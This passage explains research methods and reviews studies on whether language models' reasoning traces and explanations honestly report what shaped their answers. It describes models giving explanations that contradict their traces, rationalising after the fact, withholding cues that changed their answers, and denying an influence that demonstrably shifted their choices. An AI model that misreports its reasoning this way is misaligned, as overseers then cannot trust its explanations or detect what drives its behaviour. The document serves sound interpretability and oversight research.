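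Changing the answer letter from "A" to "B" should not trigger the check as Anthropic describes it, because the letter comes after the block. But the context would then contain reasoning that favours flat A followed by the answer B, so an objection would show only that the model had detected the contradiction. To repeat the swap test from the earlier experiments, the researcher has to leave the reasoning trace out of both versions.

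In September 2026, Anthropic introduced two features in beta that let a researcher change settings between turns without editing the history. One is a system message that applies to a single turn, which could hold the instruction to answer with A or B only. The other changes the effort level for later turns, so the model could reason at length about the choice and briefly about the explanation.

When a provider's rules are unclear, a variant of Shkolnikov's "secretly choose" experiment can show whether the model can still read its earlier reasoning. The researcher tells the model to choose a random five-digit number in its reasoning and reply only "DONE". The researcher then saves the conversation and asks for the number in twenty separate continuations of it. If all twenty give the same number, the model can almost certainly still read its reasoning. If the numbers differ, either the reasoning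 trace is gone or the model never wrote a number in it.

To find out whether an explanation uses the trace, the researcher can ask the same follow-up question in two versions of the conversation, one with the trace and the letter and one with only the letter. If, for example, 60 per cent of the explanations mention cycling when the trace is present and 2 per cent do when it is absent, the model is drawing on the trace. If both versions give the same reasons equally often, the model could have written the explanations from the question and the letter alone.

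### Comparing the explanation with the trace

Yang and colleagues measured how well models' reasoning traces agreed with the explanations they showed the user. Each explanation was the text between the trace and the final answer in the same reply, so the model always had its trace available. A follow-up explanation in a later turn could agree less well with the trace.

They looked for three kinds of mismatch. In self-disagreement, the model reaches one answer in the trace and gives another in the reply. In post-hoc rationalisation, the answers match but the reasons don't. For example, in one trace the model noted that its result wasn't among the options and might be a miscalculation, but in the reply it presented option A as correct "based on the provided information". In withholding, a cue changes the answer, but the model doesn't acknowledge this in either the trace or the reply.

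The two smallest models, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B and Qwen3 0.6B, contradicted themselves in more than 30 per cent of the cases examined. Post-hoc rationalisation was widespread in all eight models. Yang and colleagues examined only answers that had changed when they added a cue or altered the setting, for example by telling the model that it was in development instead of in use. Contradictions may be much rarer among answers that did not change.

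The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, and the paper describes no comparison with human judges. The instructions for detecting withholding told the judge that the cue was already known to have changed the model's behaviour, which may have encouraged it to find concealment. Post-hoc rationalisation is also difficult to judge, because even a fair two-sentence summary of a long trace has to leave most of it out. Narrower questions can make this easier, such as whether the explanation contains a reason that appears nowhere in the trace, and whether it leaves out the reason the model settles on by the end of the trace.

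Yang and colleagues also tried to shorten the reasoning. In one condition, they replaced the model's reasoning with a single sentence stating that the thinking was finished. In another, they told the model to stay within a token budget. Both methods increased all three kinds of inconsistency they measured. Under the budget, reasoning fell from 78 to 33 per cent of the reply for Qwen3 8B and from 83 to 37 per cent for Qwen3 4B, and withholding rose.

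Part of the increase may come from replies that the budget cut off. The researchers set the maximum length to the model's average length without a budget, so longer replies would exceed it. In one of their examples, the reply without a cue stopped before reaching an answer, and the judge counted this as a change of answer. This objection applies less to the fall in the share of reasoning, which matters because a short trace leaves less to compare follow-up explanations with.

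### How often traces mention a cue

An explanation can match the trace and still be wrong if the trace leaves out what decided the answer. Chua and Evans tested for such omissions by planting cues in knowledge questions and examining the cases where the model switched to the answer the cue suggested. They compared two early reasoning models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemini family, with six ordinary models told to think step by step. They used GPT-4o to check whether the reasoning described the cue as influencing the answer.

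| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 52% | 47% | 13% |
| Black square beside the right answer in worked examples | 17% | 28% | 3% |
| The same with a white square | 14% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 3% | 2% |
| An inserted answer presented as the model's own | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| A worked example with a wrong answer | 14% | 30% | 2% |
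| The user asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

The paper's abstract gives 54 per cent as the rate at which Gemini acknowledged the professor's opinion, while the results section gives 47 per cent. Either way, the reasoning models acknowledged most cues far more often than the ordinary models did, but the professor's opinion was the only cue they acknowledged in about half of the cases.

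The row for the inserted answer is the most relevant to follow-up questions. The researchers edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have given an answer it didn't normally give, then asked it to think again. When the model kept that answer, it hardly ever cited the earlier reply as the cause in its reasoning. A reasoning trace is therefore unlikely to show that an earlier answer has influenced the model.

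Chua and Evans suggest that training may make some influences more acceptable to mention than others. Deferring to a professor sounds more reasonable than giving up an answer because the user sounded doubtful. They also note that the reasoning models often backtrack and express confusion, which gives them a chance to mention that the professor chose something else. Both explanations are guesses, since the developers had not published how they trained the models. Neither explains the differences between the two models, such as Qwen's higher rate for the long argument and Gemini's higher rate for the wrong example.

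Length could also have raised the reasoning models' rates, since their traces were often two to five times as long as the ordinary models'. Chua and Evans therefore calculated a second score that penalises mentions of the cue when it hadn't changed the answer, and the reasoning models still did better overall. Telling the ordinary models to include all relevant factors made no significant difference.

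Some answers would have switched without any cue, which limits how high an accurate rate could be. The cues typically switched 10 to 30 per cent of the reasoning models' answers, while chance or small changes in the prompt switched 1 to 5 per cent. The wording of the judge's instructions also changed the rates, so figures from studies with different judges aren't directly comparable.

### Asking the model whether a cue affected it

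Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, combined cues with a follow-up question. They gave five models forced choices, such as which of two groups of people to save. They presented each choice without a cue, with a cue favouring one option, and with the same kind of cue favouring the other. On average, a cue shifted the choices by 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on the question set, while rerunning the question without a cue shifted them by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

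Switching reasoning on changed how much each type of cue affected the models' answers. Worked examples that favoured one group had more than three times as much effect on two of the three sets of questions. Appeals on behalf of one group, such as "I personally would prefer to save" that group, lost about two thirds of their effect in the choices about whom to save, and a smaller part in questions about social stereotypes. This may be because, in their reasoning traces, the models tended to treat the examples as evidence of a hidden rule in the task and the appeals as pressure to resist. In one case where the examples favoured right-handed people, Grok 4.1 Fast looked for a reason right-handedness might be more valuable.

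In the choices about whom to save, 17.7 per cent of the statistically significant effects were the opposite of what the cue was meant to produce. The researchers asked the model in a second turn whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence its decision and, if so, whether it had affected the choice. In 78 per cent of the runs where a cue had backfired, the model identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference.

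Some of the denials counted in that 78 per cent may be true. Suppose a model saves the older group in 50 of 100 plain runs and in 70 of 100 runs with a cue that favours the young. The cue changed at least 20 choices, but up to 50 of the 70 would have been the same without it, and in those runs a denial is accurate. If 78 per cent of the 70 runs contain a denial, that makes about 55 denials, of which at least five are false. The denials conflict with the overall pattern of choices, but nobody can tell from a single run whether its denial is false.

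The result also depends heavily on the model. In the choices about whom to save, GPT-5.2 denied the effect in 83 per cent of its backfires, while DeepSeek V3.2 had only a few backfires and said in 92 per cent of them that the cue had pushed it the other way. The question to both models mentioned a possible attempt to influence them, so these answers don't show how often a plain "Why did you choose that?" would lead a model to mention the cue.

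The models in these two studies came out in 2024 and 2025, so their rates may not hold for Claude Opus 5.5 or the GPT-6 models. Researchers using newer models have to measure the rate again with the cues that matter to their study.

### What the trace can and cannot settle

When a planted cue changes the model's choices, the researcher can compare the trace with the explanation for each run. In the flats example, the cue might be a professor's recommendation of flat B.

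| Trace mentions the professor's influence | Explanation mentions it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The two agree with each other and with the known cause |
| Yes | No | The explanation leaves out an influence that the model had written down, if the trace was still available to it |
| No | Yes | The model may have worked out the influence from the prompt when the researcher asked |
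| No | No | The texts agree, but both leave out the cause |

Judging explanations only by whether they match the trace would count the last row as a success and the third as a failure, although only the third row's explanation mentions the cause. The main standard therefore has to be the model's choices with and without the cue. The trace is most useful in the second row, where it shows that the model had the information to report. Even there, the model may have settled on flat B before it wrote about the professor, since researchers can sometimes decode an answer before the trace begins.
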